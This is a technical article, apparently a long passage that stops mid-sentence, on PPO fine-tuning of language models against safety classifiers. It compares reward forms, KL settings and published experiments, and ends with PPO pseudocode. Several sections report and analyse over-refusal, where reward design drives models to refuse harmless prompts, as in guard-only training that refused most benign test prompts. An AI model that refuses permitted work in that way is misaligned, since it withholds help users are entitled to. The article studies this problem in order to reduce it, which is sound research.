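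*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only counteracts a pull toward collapse that the objective itself creates, which is why $\beta$ needs careful tuning. The paper divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse.

The formula gives the end point of training, but PPO may stop well short of it, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of this objective, in which sampling and credit assignment, among other parts, can go wrong. Stopping early is another way to limit how far the policy moves. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. At the same distance, the penalty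 can give a higher proxy reward, but not a higher true reward.

### Log probability as a filter

One combination of score and $\beta$ has an especially simple meaning. If $r = \log p$ and $\beta = 1$, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is just $p$, the classifier's probability that the response is safe. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{safe}\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,P(\text{safe}\mid x,y')} = P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,\text{safe})$$

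This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the "safe" label as the evidence. The result is the reference model's distribution over responses, conditioned on that label. Korbak and colleagues derive this result in their appendix, using the log probability that a text is non-offensive as the reward.

A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with probability $p$. Out of 1,000 responses in the example, this filter would keep 270 of the 300 helpful answers, 198 of the 200 refusals and 10 of the 500 harmful responses. Of the 478 responses kept, 56.5% are helpful, 41.4% are refusals and 2.1% are harmful. Each kept response takes about 2.1 attempts on average. PPO instead trains the policy to write acceptable responses on the first attempt. Korbak and colleagues treat the two methods as different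 ways of approximating the same target.

The filter's quality depends on the classifier's probabilities, so a developer should first calibrate them on the reference model's responses. If the score is the logit of a two-label classifier, temperature scaling has the same effect as changing $\beta$. If the score is $\log p$, temperature scaling changes the relative gaps between responses, so it can change the target in ways that no choice of $\beta$ would reproduce.

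For any $\beta$, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the filter stricter. With $\beta = 0.5$ the weight is $p^2$, as if each response had to pass two independent draws of the filter. That cuts the harmful share in the example from 2.1% to 0.05%, while the helpful share only falls from 56.5% to 55.3%. With $\beta = 0.05$ each response has to pass 20 draws. A helpful answer with $p = 0.90$ then usually fails at least once, and refusals make up 82% of the total.

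A strict rule is the limiting case, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never swear. The target distribution gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. PPO can't use the logarithm of a 0/1 verdict as a reward, because it is minus infinity when a response fails. But using the verdict itself as the reward, with a small $\beta$, comes close to the target. At $\beta = 0.05$, passing multiplies a response's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

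### How a small β favours refusal

The default $\beta$ in TRL's PPO trainer is 0.05, so the second row of this table applies to a developer who keeps the default settings and uses the probability as the score.

| Score | $\beta$ | Harmful | Helpful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | 1 | 0.021 | 0.565 | 0.414 |
| $p$ | 0.05 | Below 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Logit | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
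| Verdict (threshold 0.5) | 0.05 | Below 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under the reference model, the odds are three to two in favour of the helpful answer over the refusal. Under the ideal policy in the second row, they are four to one in favour of the refusal. The classifier's probability is 0.09 higher for the refusal, and dividing that by a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives 1.8, so the odds of refusing are multiplied by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. With $\beta$ this small, a slight difference in the classifier's confidence makes refusing much more likely.

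That preference makes the policy hardly any safer. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 would leave the harmful share at about 0.01% and nearly double the helpful share, to 38%. At $\beta = 0.22$, help and refusal are equally likely, and 1.6% of responses are harmful. A much larger $\beta$ defeats the purpose, since 29% of responses are harmful at $\beta = 1$. When the score spans only one point, suppressing harm requires a fairly small $\beta$, which also magnifies gaps between acceptable responses.

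The gap of 0.09 may not be meaningful either. Even the best-calibrated guard that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested had an average calibration error above 0.09, so the gap could easily come from the classifier's biases, such as lower confidence whenever a response names a drug or a weapon.

For a fairer comparison of the forms, one can choose $\beta$ so that each leaves the same harmful share, 2.1%:

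| Score | $\beta$ | Helpful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (threshold 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| $\log p$ | 1 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| $p$ | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Logit | 1.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

The logit produces the most refusals here because it keeps increasing the reward as the classifier becomes more certain. The verdict does best, but only because its threshold happens to fall in the right place. With the threshold at 0.95, a policy that suppressed harm would have to refuse almost every time. If the classifier had given the helpful answer and the refusal equal probabilities, all four forms would have kept their original ratio of three to two. It is therefore worth comparing the classifier's scores for some safe answers and refusals to the same prompts before choosing a form.

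*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument for using $\log p$ rather than the logit. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being good. With $\beta = 1$, the logit multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while $\log p$ multiplies it by only 1.01. A person would see little difference between the two responses, and the scoring model probably can't tell them apart reliably. This also matters on harmless prompts, where nearly every response is safe but a policy trained on the logit still drifts towards those the classifier scores as safest.

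They tested the idea with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using preference reward models with 220 million parameters, and ran each kind of reward at several KL penalty strengths. The log form gave a better trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the raw reward, performance decayed when the policy moved far from the starting model. One of the two judges was a larger model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The experiment supports $\log p$ for preference rewards, but it didn't test a safety classifier, which is a somewhat different case.

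A preference reward has no natural zero, so Wang and colleagues first subtract the reward of a reference response. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. This step may not suit a safety classifier. In the example, subtracting the refusal's logit would move the point where the score levels off from near-certain safety to well beyond it. Help and refusal would then come out at 0.20 and 0.80, the same as when using the probability with $\beta = 0.05$.

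Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong training target and failing to reach the target. A developer can check for the first problem before running PPO by sampling a few hundred responses per prompt from the reference model, scoring them, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and calculating the weighted share of refusals. This share estimates how often the ideal policy would refuse. If it would refuse 80% of the time, better optimisation won't help. The estimate becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is so small that a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight, but that is also a sign that $\beta$ may be too small for training.

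### Hugging Face's detoxification experiment

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, from around early 2023, compared several of these forms. The company trained three open models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. All three had previously been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

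The reward came from a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a network that labels text. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* defines hate for this classifier as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. The definition excludes other kinds of harmful text, including dangerous instructions.

The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with toxicity scores. Hugging Face kept only prompts that scored above 0.3, because otherwise the models would rarely write toxic text and PPO would have little to learn from. Even the most toxic of the four candidates for the smallest model averaged only 0.02 on the reward classifier. Training used the first 10 to 15 tokens of each prompt. Longer openings led to more toxic text but did not affect how well training converged.

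Hugging Face tried three scores: the probability of the "neutral" label, the log of the toxicity score, and the raw output for "neutral". Training converged most smoothly with the raw output, probably because most continuations were harmless, so their "neutral" probabilities were close to 1 while their raw outputs still varied. The company gives no figures for this comparison, and smoother convergence doesn't show that the resulting policy is better.

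The raw output also differs from the logit in the tables above. That logit is the "neutral" output minus the "toxic" output, but Hugging Face's code uses only the "neutral" output. A response can raise that number without becoming any more likely to be classified as neutral, if the "toxic" output rises at least as much. Subtracting the two outputs avoids this problem.

The larger models were harder to train, and their output collapsed when the learning rate was too high. Larger mini-batches helped. Hugging Face fit GPT-J on one 40-gigabyte GPU by storing the weights in bfloat16 and freezing some layers, which the policy shared with the reference model.

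For the test, each model continued toxic comments from a different dataset, wiki_toxic, for 30 tokens. The figures are mean toxicity scores over 400 samples.

| Model | Before PPO | After PPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

The scores varied widely within each model, with standard deviations from 0.21 to 0.32. If the samples are independent, the drop is about five standard errors for GPT-Neo 2.7B, about two and a half for the smallest model, and less than one for GPT-J, so chance could explain the GPT-J drop. Hugging Face called the gap for GPT-J less clear and suggested larger mini-batches and fewer frozen layers.

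The evaluation script, which the GitHub user younesbelkada (2023) posted as *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, scores responses with a classifier called da-electra-hatespeech-detection, not the RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. The script uses the same dataset, sample count and response length as the published test. Hugging Face's account of the experiment names only the "toxicity" metric from its evaluation library, which loads the RoBERTa classifier unless a script overrides that default, as this one does.

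The test apparently did use a separate classifier, but one for the wrong language. According to alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the model detects offensive text in Danish. The documentation in Hugging Face's code for the metric compares it with the RoBERTa classifier on two English sentences, "she went to the library" and a crude insult. The Danish classifier gives them toxicity scores of 0.018 and 0.020, while the RoBERTa classifier gives them 0.0002 and 0.86.

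Two sentences are a very small sample, and the wide spread of the published scores means that the Danish classifier, if it did produce them, scored some English continuations much higher than others. It may have recognised swear words that Danish speakers also use. Still, a 51% drop on a Danish classifier is weak evidence that toxicity in English fell by half. The trained models were public, so the obvious check is to score their output again with an English classifier that wasn't used in training. Hugging Face's *Examples* page now lists PPO scripts for stylistic continuation and summarisation, but no longer lists the detoxification script.

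*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem better. It also trains on RealToxicityPrompts, and its score is the negative of the toxicity probability from the classifier toxic-bert. This equals $p - 1$, so it has the same optimum as $p$. The paper replaces standard PPO with a risk-averse policy-gradient method that maximises the average reward among the worst responses to each prompt, so that many safe responses can't make up for a few terrible ones. On the worst 20% of responses, the mean toxicity probability of a 70-million-parameter model fell from 0.46 to about 0.11. The main results rely on the same classifier as the reward, so the paper also used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the responses for safety. Gemma rated the untrained model's responses safer at most 2.4% of the time.

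## Adding helpfulness and refusal terms to the reward

If the reward consists only of a safety score, a policy that over-refuses scores highest, and better optimisation only produces that policy sooner. Developers therefore add terms that reward a useful answer more than a refusal. The size of this difference is hard to set, because penalising refusals too heavily trains the policy to risk answering dangerous requests.

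### Why a safety score alone rewards refusal

Suppose a response scores 1 if the classifier passes it and 0 if the classifier flags it. For a given prompt, let $q$ be the probability that the classifier flags an attempt to answer. An attempt scores $1-q$ on average, while a refusal scores 1 or very nearly 1. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the classifier would flag only one answer in a thousand.

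Training can make a network refuse more often than the formula for the ideal policy predicts. Under that formula, with a pass-or-fail verdict, helpful answers that pass keep their original odds against refusals. But the formula treats each complete response separately, as if training could raise the probability of exactly the answers that pass. A real network generalises across responses, so if half its attempts at some kind of question fail and it can't predict which half, the easiest way to raise the score is to stop answering questions of that kind.

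Adding harmless prompts to the training set doesn't correct this, because a refusal to explain how to boil an egg also scores 1. Harmless prompts help only once the reward scores answers and refusals differently.

Rewards learned from human judgements can have the same gap. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a reward model partly on human safety comparisons and ran PPO against it. The first policy had a "perfect" safety score but refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered. The comparisons for harmless prompts had included too few refusals with low ratings, so the reward model did not learn to penalize refusals of those prompts.

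### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The Qwen Team measured the effect of the extra reward terms by training the same model with and without them. The model was Qwen3-4B, which can either reason before it answers (thinking mode) or answer at once. A frozen Qwen3Guard-4B scored its responses. Instead of PPO, the team used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per response rather than one per token.

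All the training prompts were harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, some plain and some disguised. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because identical verdicts provide no contrast for the policy to learn from. That left 13,700 training samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise, so "Controversial" counted as a failure. The hybrid reward brought in a second model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which rates helpfulness. Writing $h$ for its rating, the reward was

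$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Qwen3Guard also supplied the refusal label, which it prints on a separate line of its output. The −10 and −5 are maximum scores, so an unsafe answer cannot score above −10 however helpful it is, and an unhelpful unsafe answer can score lower.

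The team judged safety with two other models, the language model Qwen3-235B and the guard model WildGuard, to avoid grading the policy with its own reward. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. All figures are percentages. Arena-Hard compares the policy's answers to general requests with another model's, and the last three columns show results on tests of mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge.

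| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
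| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, a model that refused every harmful prompt must also have refused about 135 of the benign ones (64%).

Over-refusal hardly affects scores on the standard benchmarks. The guard-only model lost one point on Arena-Hard in non-thinking mode and did slightly better at mathematics. Detecting over-refusal requires prompts that look risky but aren't, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from the XSTest benchmark.

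The hybrid model refused less often than the original, and by the same arithmetic at least 94% of the harmful prompts got a response other than a refusal. WildGuard rated about one in 50 of those answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated about one in seven unsafe. Their ratings of the guard-only model matched almost perfectly, because refusals are easy to judge. WildGuard may make the same mistakes as the guard that supplied the reward, and Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, since Qwen models labelled most of Qwen3Guard's training data. It is more prudent to plan with the lower safety figure, which comes from Qwen3-235B.

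The hybrid reward may have hurt performance in thinking mode, where the GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2, though the Qwen Team gives no margins of error. The experiment also can't show whether the helpfulness rating or the refusal penalty mattered more. The team doesn't specify whether "Controversial" still counted as unsafe under the hybrid reward. If it didn't, the hybrid policy was also trained against a more lenient classifier.

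### How large the penalties should be

The hybrid formula rewards attempting an answer over refusing, even when the risk of being flagged is substantial. If a helpful answer earns $h = 2$, an attempt that the classifier flags with probability $q$ earns $2(1-q) - 10q = 2 - 12q$ on average, while a refusal earns −5. Attempting is therefore better when $q$ is below 7/12, or about 58%. A policy whose attempts are flagged half the time averages −4, which is still better than refusing. Under the guard-only reward, the same threshold is zero.

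In general, if an unsafe answer costs $u$ and a refusal costs $c$, the break-even probability is

$$q^* = \frac{h + c}{h + u}$$

This lets a developer choose an acceptable risk and calculate the penalties from it. If the policy should attempt an answer only when the chance of a flag is below 5%, and $h$ is 2, a refusal penalty of 5 requires an unsafe penalty of 138. With no refusal penalty, an unsafe penalty of 38 is enough. With penalties this large, one flagged response can outweigh everything else in a batch.

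The threshold applies to the chance that an answer is flagged, not the chance that it is harmful. If the classifier flags three quarters of harmful answers and no harmless ones, a 58% chance of a flag means a 78% chance of harm.

The calculation also leaves out a third kind of response, in which the model declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest, perhaps with safety information. Under the hybrid reward, such a response receives its full helpfulness rating, which probably explains how the trained model became safer while refusing so little. The reward also depends on the refusal label, and on one benchmark, 17% of the responses that Qwen3Guard-4B labelled as refusals were not refusals.

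Another weakness is that the penalty applies to every refusal, including those a developer would want. When a request has no safe partial answer, even a short, polite refusal scores at most −5.

### Llama 2's switch between two models

Meta had met the same conflict in 2023, when it trained the chat version of Llama 2 with PPO. It built two reward models from human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each with an output between 0 and 1. Writing these as $R_h$ and $R_s$, the combined score was

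$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tags marked prompts that might draw unsafe responses. On all other prompts, the reward came from the safety model only when its score fell below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it (a recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, a harmful response above the threshold would receive its full helpfulness score.

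The reward didn't include helpfulness on tagged prompts, so a refusal could earn the top score even if the prompt had a safe answer. Careless tagging is therefore a direct cause of over-refusal.

The switch also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. Meta took the logit of $R_c$, so on an untagged prompt a response with $R_s = 0.14$ scored −1.8, while the same response with $R_s = 0.16$ and $R_h = 0.9$ would score 2.2. The reward can even rank an unsafe response above a safe one. A safe but useless answer with $R_h = 0.05$ scored −2.9, below the response flagged as unsafe. The Qwen Team's ceilings make this reversal much rarer, because a safe answer would need a helpfulness rating below −10 to rank below an unsafe one.

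Finally, Meta whitened the scores, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This stabilised training and kept the scores in proportion to the KL penalty, whose coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. But whitening also makes the relative strength of the KL penalty depend on the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 as the policy becomes more uniform, the same difference in raw score between two responses becomes four times as large after whitening, while $\beta$ stays the same.

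Before running PPO on Llama 2, Meta fine-tuned the model on its own highest-scoring responses, so the results don't isolate the effect of this reward.

### Safety as a constraint

Fixed penalties and thresholds embody a guess about how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) let the training run adjust that trade-off. They trained a reward model $R$ on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ on comparisons of harmfulness. The cost model also learned from safe and unsafe labels, so that harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. PPO then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

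$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets the strictness. With $d = 3$, the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add the cost to the objective with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the weight during training:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

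Here $\eta$ is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent costs estimates $J_C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the cost is over the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls when the policy is safer than required, which gives helpfulness more weight.

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used $d = 3$ and $\eta = 0.04$ and started $\lambda$ at 1. If the average cost is −1, the typical response is harmless, but the average is still 2 above the target of −3. $\ln\lambda$ then rises by $0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.08$, so $\lambda$ becomes $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08. If the average cost were −4 instead, $\lambda$ would fall to about 0.96.

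Each step is proportional to $\lambda$ itself, so $\lambda$ grows faster the longer a violation persists. If the average cost stayed at −1, $\lambda$ would reach 1.6 after five updates and 4.0 after ten.

PPO estimates one advantage for the reward, $A_R$, and another for the cost, $A_C$, which normally takes two value models. Leaving clipping aside, the update is equivalent to using a single advantage:

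$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

If a token has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the combined advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.25, so PPO makes the token more likely. At $\lambda = 4$ it is −0.2, so PPO makes the token less likely. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the updates from growing with $\lambda$. The paper also splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, so after the division its coefficient is $\beta/2$ for any $\lambda$.

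The published formula combines two separately clipped losses. It gives the cost loss PPO's usual clipped form and then reverses its sign, which removes the limit on how far one batch can lower the probability of a high-cost token. Combining the advantages first and clipping once keeps this limit.

Over three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human evaluators found the final model much more helpful than the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because the researchers also retrained both scoring models between rounds and, from the second round, added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions.

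A better test of the multiplier is their comparison with a fixed weight, $R - \nu C$. They tried seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the best values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive version in GPT-4's evaluation. This doesn't necessarily count against the Qwen Team's hybrid reward, because a sufficiently helpful answer can make up for any amount of harm in a weighted sum, but not under a ceiling.

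Dai and colleagues also tried using the logits of a safety classifier as the cost, as someone with an off-the-shelf guard might. Harmlessness improved far less than with their own cost model. They attribute the difference to the comparisons used to train the cost model, which teach it to rank two unsafe answers by how bad they are.

A developer can still replace the cost model with a frozen classifier, but the settings won't carry over. Suppose the cost is the classifier's probability of harm and the limit is an average of 2%. A policy averaging 8% has four times the allowed cost, yet $J_C$ is only 0.06, and with $\eta = 0.04$ one update would raise the multiplier only from 1 to 1.0024.

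The limit also has to allow for false alarms. If the classifier flags 5% of harmless answers, a policy that never writes anything harmful will still exceed a 2% limit. The multiplier then keeps rising until the policy shifts to text that the classifier flags less often, and refusals are the easiest such text to produce.

### Rule-based rewards

None of the rewards so far specifies when the model should refuse. Mu and colleagues specified this by using a written policy to sort prompts into those that call for a brief refusal, a gentler refusal (when a user mentions self-harm, for instance), or a normal answer.

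For each type, they ranked possible responses by simple yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" or "complies". For a prompt that calls for refusal, a brief apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal lower, and compliance lowest. For a harmless prompt, compliance ranks highest.

A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the output of an ordinary helpfulness model:

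$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weights come from synthetic examples with known rankings. For each pair, with $a$ better than $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

This loss is zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a 3 and a perfect refusal a 1, the rules have to add at least 3 more points to the refusal than to the instructions. Each prompt type has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop, and a developer can check the rankings before running PPO.

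The researchers compared three PPO policies in a blind evaluation, with members of their own team as judges:

| Training signal | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the data that had caused blanket refusal was repaired, the human-data policy in this table declined 15% of harmless prompts. The paper favours the rule-based policy because it has the best F1 score, which weights the two columns equally. A developer who cares more about the first column could reasonably choose differently. Llama Guard 2, which wasn't part of the reward, ranked the policies in the same order on a set of unsafe real-world prompts, passing 86% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 95% from the rule-based one and 99% from the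 one trained on human safety data.

The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest of four graders judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused harmless prompts more often. Raising the share of prompts that call for refusal made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

A project with a guard model can use a simpler version of the Qwen Team's hybrid reward. If each training prompt has a label for whether the policy should answer it, the reward can penalise refusals only on the prompts it should answer. That would remove the main oddity of the hybrid reward, but it requires labelling the prompts.

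### Training on the worst responses

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce rare but serious failures. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. With a limit of −3, a policy passes if 90 responses each have a cost of −5 and ten harmful ones each have a cost of +10, since the average is −3.5.

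The risk-averse method from Liu and colleagues addresses this. Its objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_t \left\{ t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - G,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

Here $G$ is a response's score minus its KL penalty, and the best $t$ is the cut-off between the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses and the rest. Suppose that of ten responses to a prompt, eight score −0.05, one scores −0.40 and one scores −0.90. Their mean is −0.17, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ the CVaR is the average of the worst two, −0.65. Improving the eight mild scores to a perfect 0 would raise the mean to −0.13 but not change the CVaR.

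PPO still updates the policy. A small extra network predicts $t$ for each prompt, and each response's reward becomes $t - \max(t-G,0)/\alpha$, apart from a correction for the KL penalty. With $t = -0.40$, nine of the ten responses get the same reward, −0.40, and the worst gets −2.90. Small differences in classifier score among acceptable answers therefore no longer affect the reward, even if refusals score slightly higher.

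The choice of $\alpha$ made a large difference in tests with a 70-million-parameter model. An earlier risk-averse method that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline had an average toxicity of 0.105 on the worst 20% of responses when trained with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 0.292 when trained with $\alpha = 0.9$. Average toxicity on the worst 80% was no higher with the stricter setting, $\alpha = 0.1$. But that setting did worse on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the average probability of positive sentiment on the worst 80% was 0.79, compared with 0.89 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

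The main experiments measure neither refusals nor helpfulness, so the effect on over-refusal is an open question, though the arithmetic suggests it could be substantial. If a policy either always attempts an answer to a prompt or always refuses, a tail objective multiplies the penalty for a small risk by $1/\alpha$. With the hybrid penalties and $\alpha = 0.2$, attempting an answer would score better than refusing only while the chance of a flag was below 12%, compared with 58% for the ordinary average. The lower threshold may well be better for dangerous subjects, but without a helpfulness term, the objective still favours refusal at any risk above zero.

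False alarms are a bigger problem for a tail objective than for an average, because they are among the worst scores. In the earlier example, where 1% of the policy's responses were harmful, 85% of the classifier's flags were wrong, and a tail objective would concentrate on the flagged responses.

Estimating the tail also takes many samples. The researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ leaves about three in the tail. They offer no rule for choosing $\alpha$, but their policy takes it as an input, so an operator can change it after training. They recommend restricting the range of $\alpha$ in sensitive uses, since a user could otherwise make the policy less cautious.

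### Choosing a remedy

Only one of these experiments compares remedies with each other, testing fixed weights against an adaptive one. The remedies differ in what a developer has to set and in what goes wrong if they set it badly.

| Remedy | What to tune | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties with ceilings | Penalties for unsafe answers and refusals, relative to the helpfulness scores | Risky attempts pay if the unsafe penalty is too small; justified refusals cost as much as needless ones |
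| Switch between two models | Prompt tags and the safety threshold | Missed harm earns a full helpfulness score; tagged but harmless prompts draw refusals |
| Constraint with a multiplier | Cost limit, starting value and learning rate of $\lambda$ | A limit below the false-alarm rate forces refusals; very safe answers offset harmful ones |
| Rule-based rewards | Prompt types, rankings and grader instructions | A wrong prompt type rewards the wrong behaviour; a weak grader increases refusals |
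| Tail objective | The share $\alpha$ and the number of samples per prompt | False alarms dominate the tail; refusal remains optimal without a helpfulness term |

For a first run with a frozen classifier, fixed penalties are the easiest to reason about, because the break-even formula shows how much risk they permit. The formula needs realistic numbers, so a developer should first score a few hundred of the starting policy's answers with the helpfulness model. If the model scores ordinary good answers around −6, a ceiling of −5 doesn't discourage refusals.

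## The PPO update, step by step

In each training cycle, PPO uses the scores of a fresh batch of responses to compute an advantage for every token, takes a few gradient steps and then discards the batch.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, and TRL's PPO trainer follows its implementation. The reproduction used a million responses in batches of 512, so the cycle ran about 1,950 times.

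```
reference = frozen copy of policy

repeat until the response budget runs out:

    # Sample
    responses = policy writes an answer to each prompt in the batch
    old_logp  = log probability of each token under the policy
    ref_logp  = log probability of each token under the reference
    old_V     = value model's prediction before each token

    # Score, then charge for divergence
    reward[t]     = -beta * (old_logp[t] - ref_logp[t])
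    reward[last] += classifier score
    reward[last] -= penalty, if the response has no end token

    # Estimate advantages, working backwards
    next_A = 0; next_V = 0
    for t = last down to first:
        delta  = reward[t] + gamma * next_V - old_V[t]
        A[t]   = delta + gamma * lam * next_A
        next_A = A[t]; next_V = old_V[t]
    target = A + old_V
    A = (A - mean of A) / standard deviation of A, over the batch

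    # Update both networks, reusing the same batch
    repeat 4 times:
        ratio       = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
        policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * A,
                                clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A))
        V_clip      = clip(new_V, old_V - eps_v, old_V + eps_v)
        value_loss  = 0.5 * mean(max((new_V - target)^2,
                                     (V_clip - target)^2))
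        take a gradient step on policy_loss + 0.1 * value_loss
```

Everything computed above the inner loop stays fixed during the four passes. Only `new_logp` and `new_V` change, because each gradient step updates the policy and the value model.

### From one score to token rewards

The classifier gives one score per response, while the KL penalty applies to every token. For token $y_t$, write $c_t$ for the prompt and all the tokens before it, and let $\ell_t$ be the log ratio between the policy that sampled the token and the reference model:

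$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

With $S$ for the classifier's score and $T$ for the number of tokens, the token reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\,\ell_t & \text{if } t < T \\ S(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_T & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

The per-token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, so the per-token rewards add up to the score minus the full KL penalty.

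Suppose someone asks what to do about a child who has drunk bleach, and the policy answers "Call poison control", which is four tokens including the end token. The classifier scores the answer 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The third token has a log ratio of 0.2, so its reward is $-0.05 \times 0.2 = -0.01$. The last token has a log ratio of 0.1 and also receives the classifier score, so its reward is $0.9 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.895$.

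### Estimating advantages

Let $V_t$ be the reward that the value model still expects just before token $y_t$. If the prediction rises after a token, the token probably helped. The change, plus any reward received on the way, is

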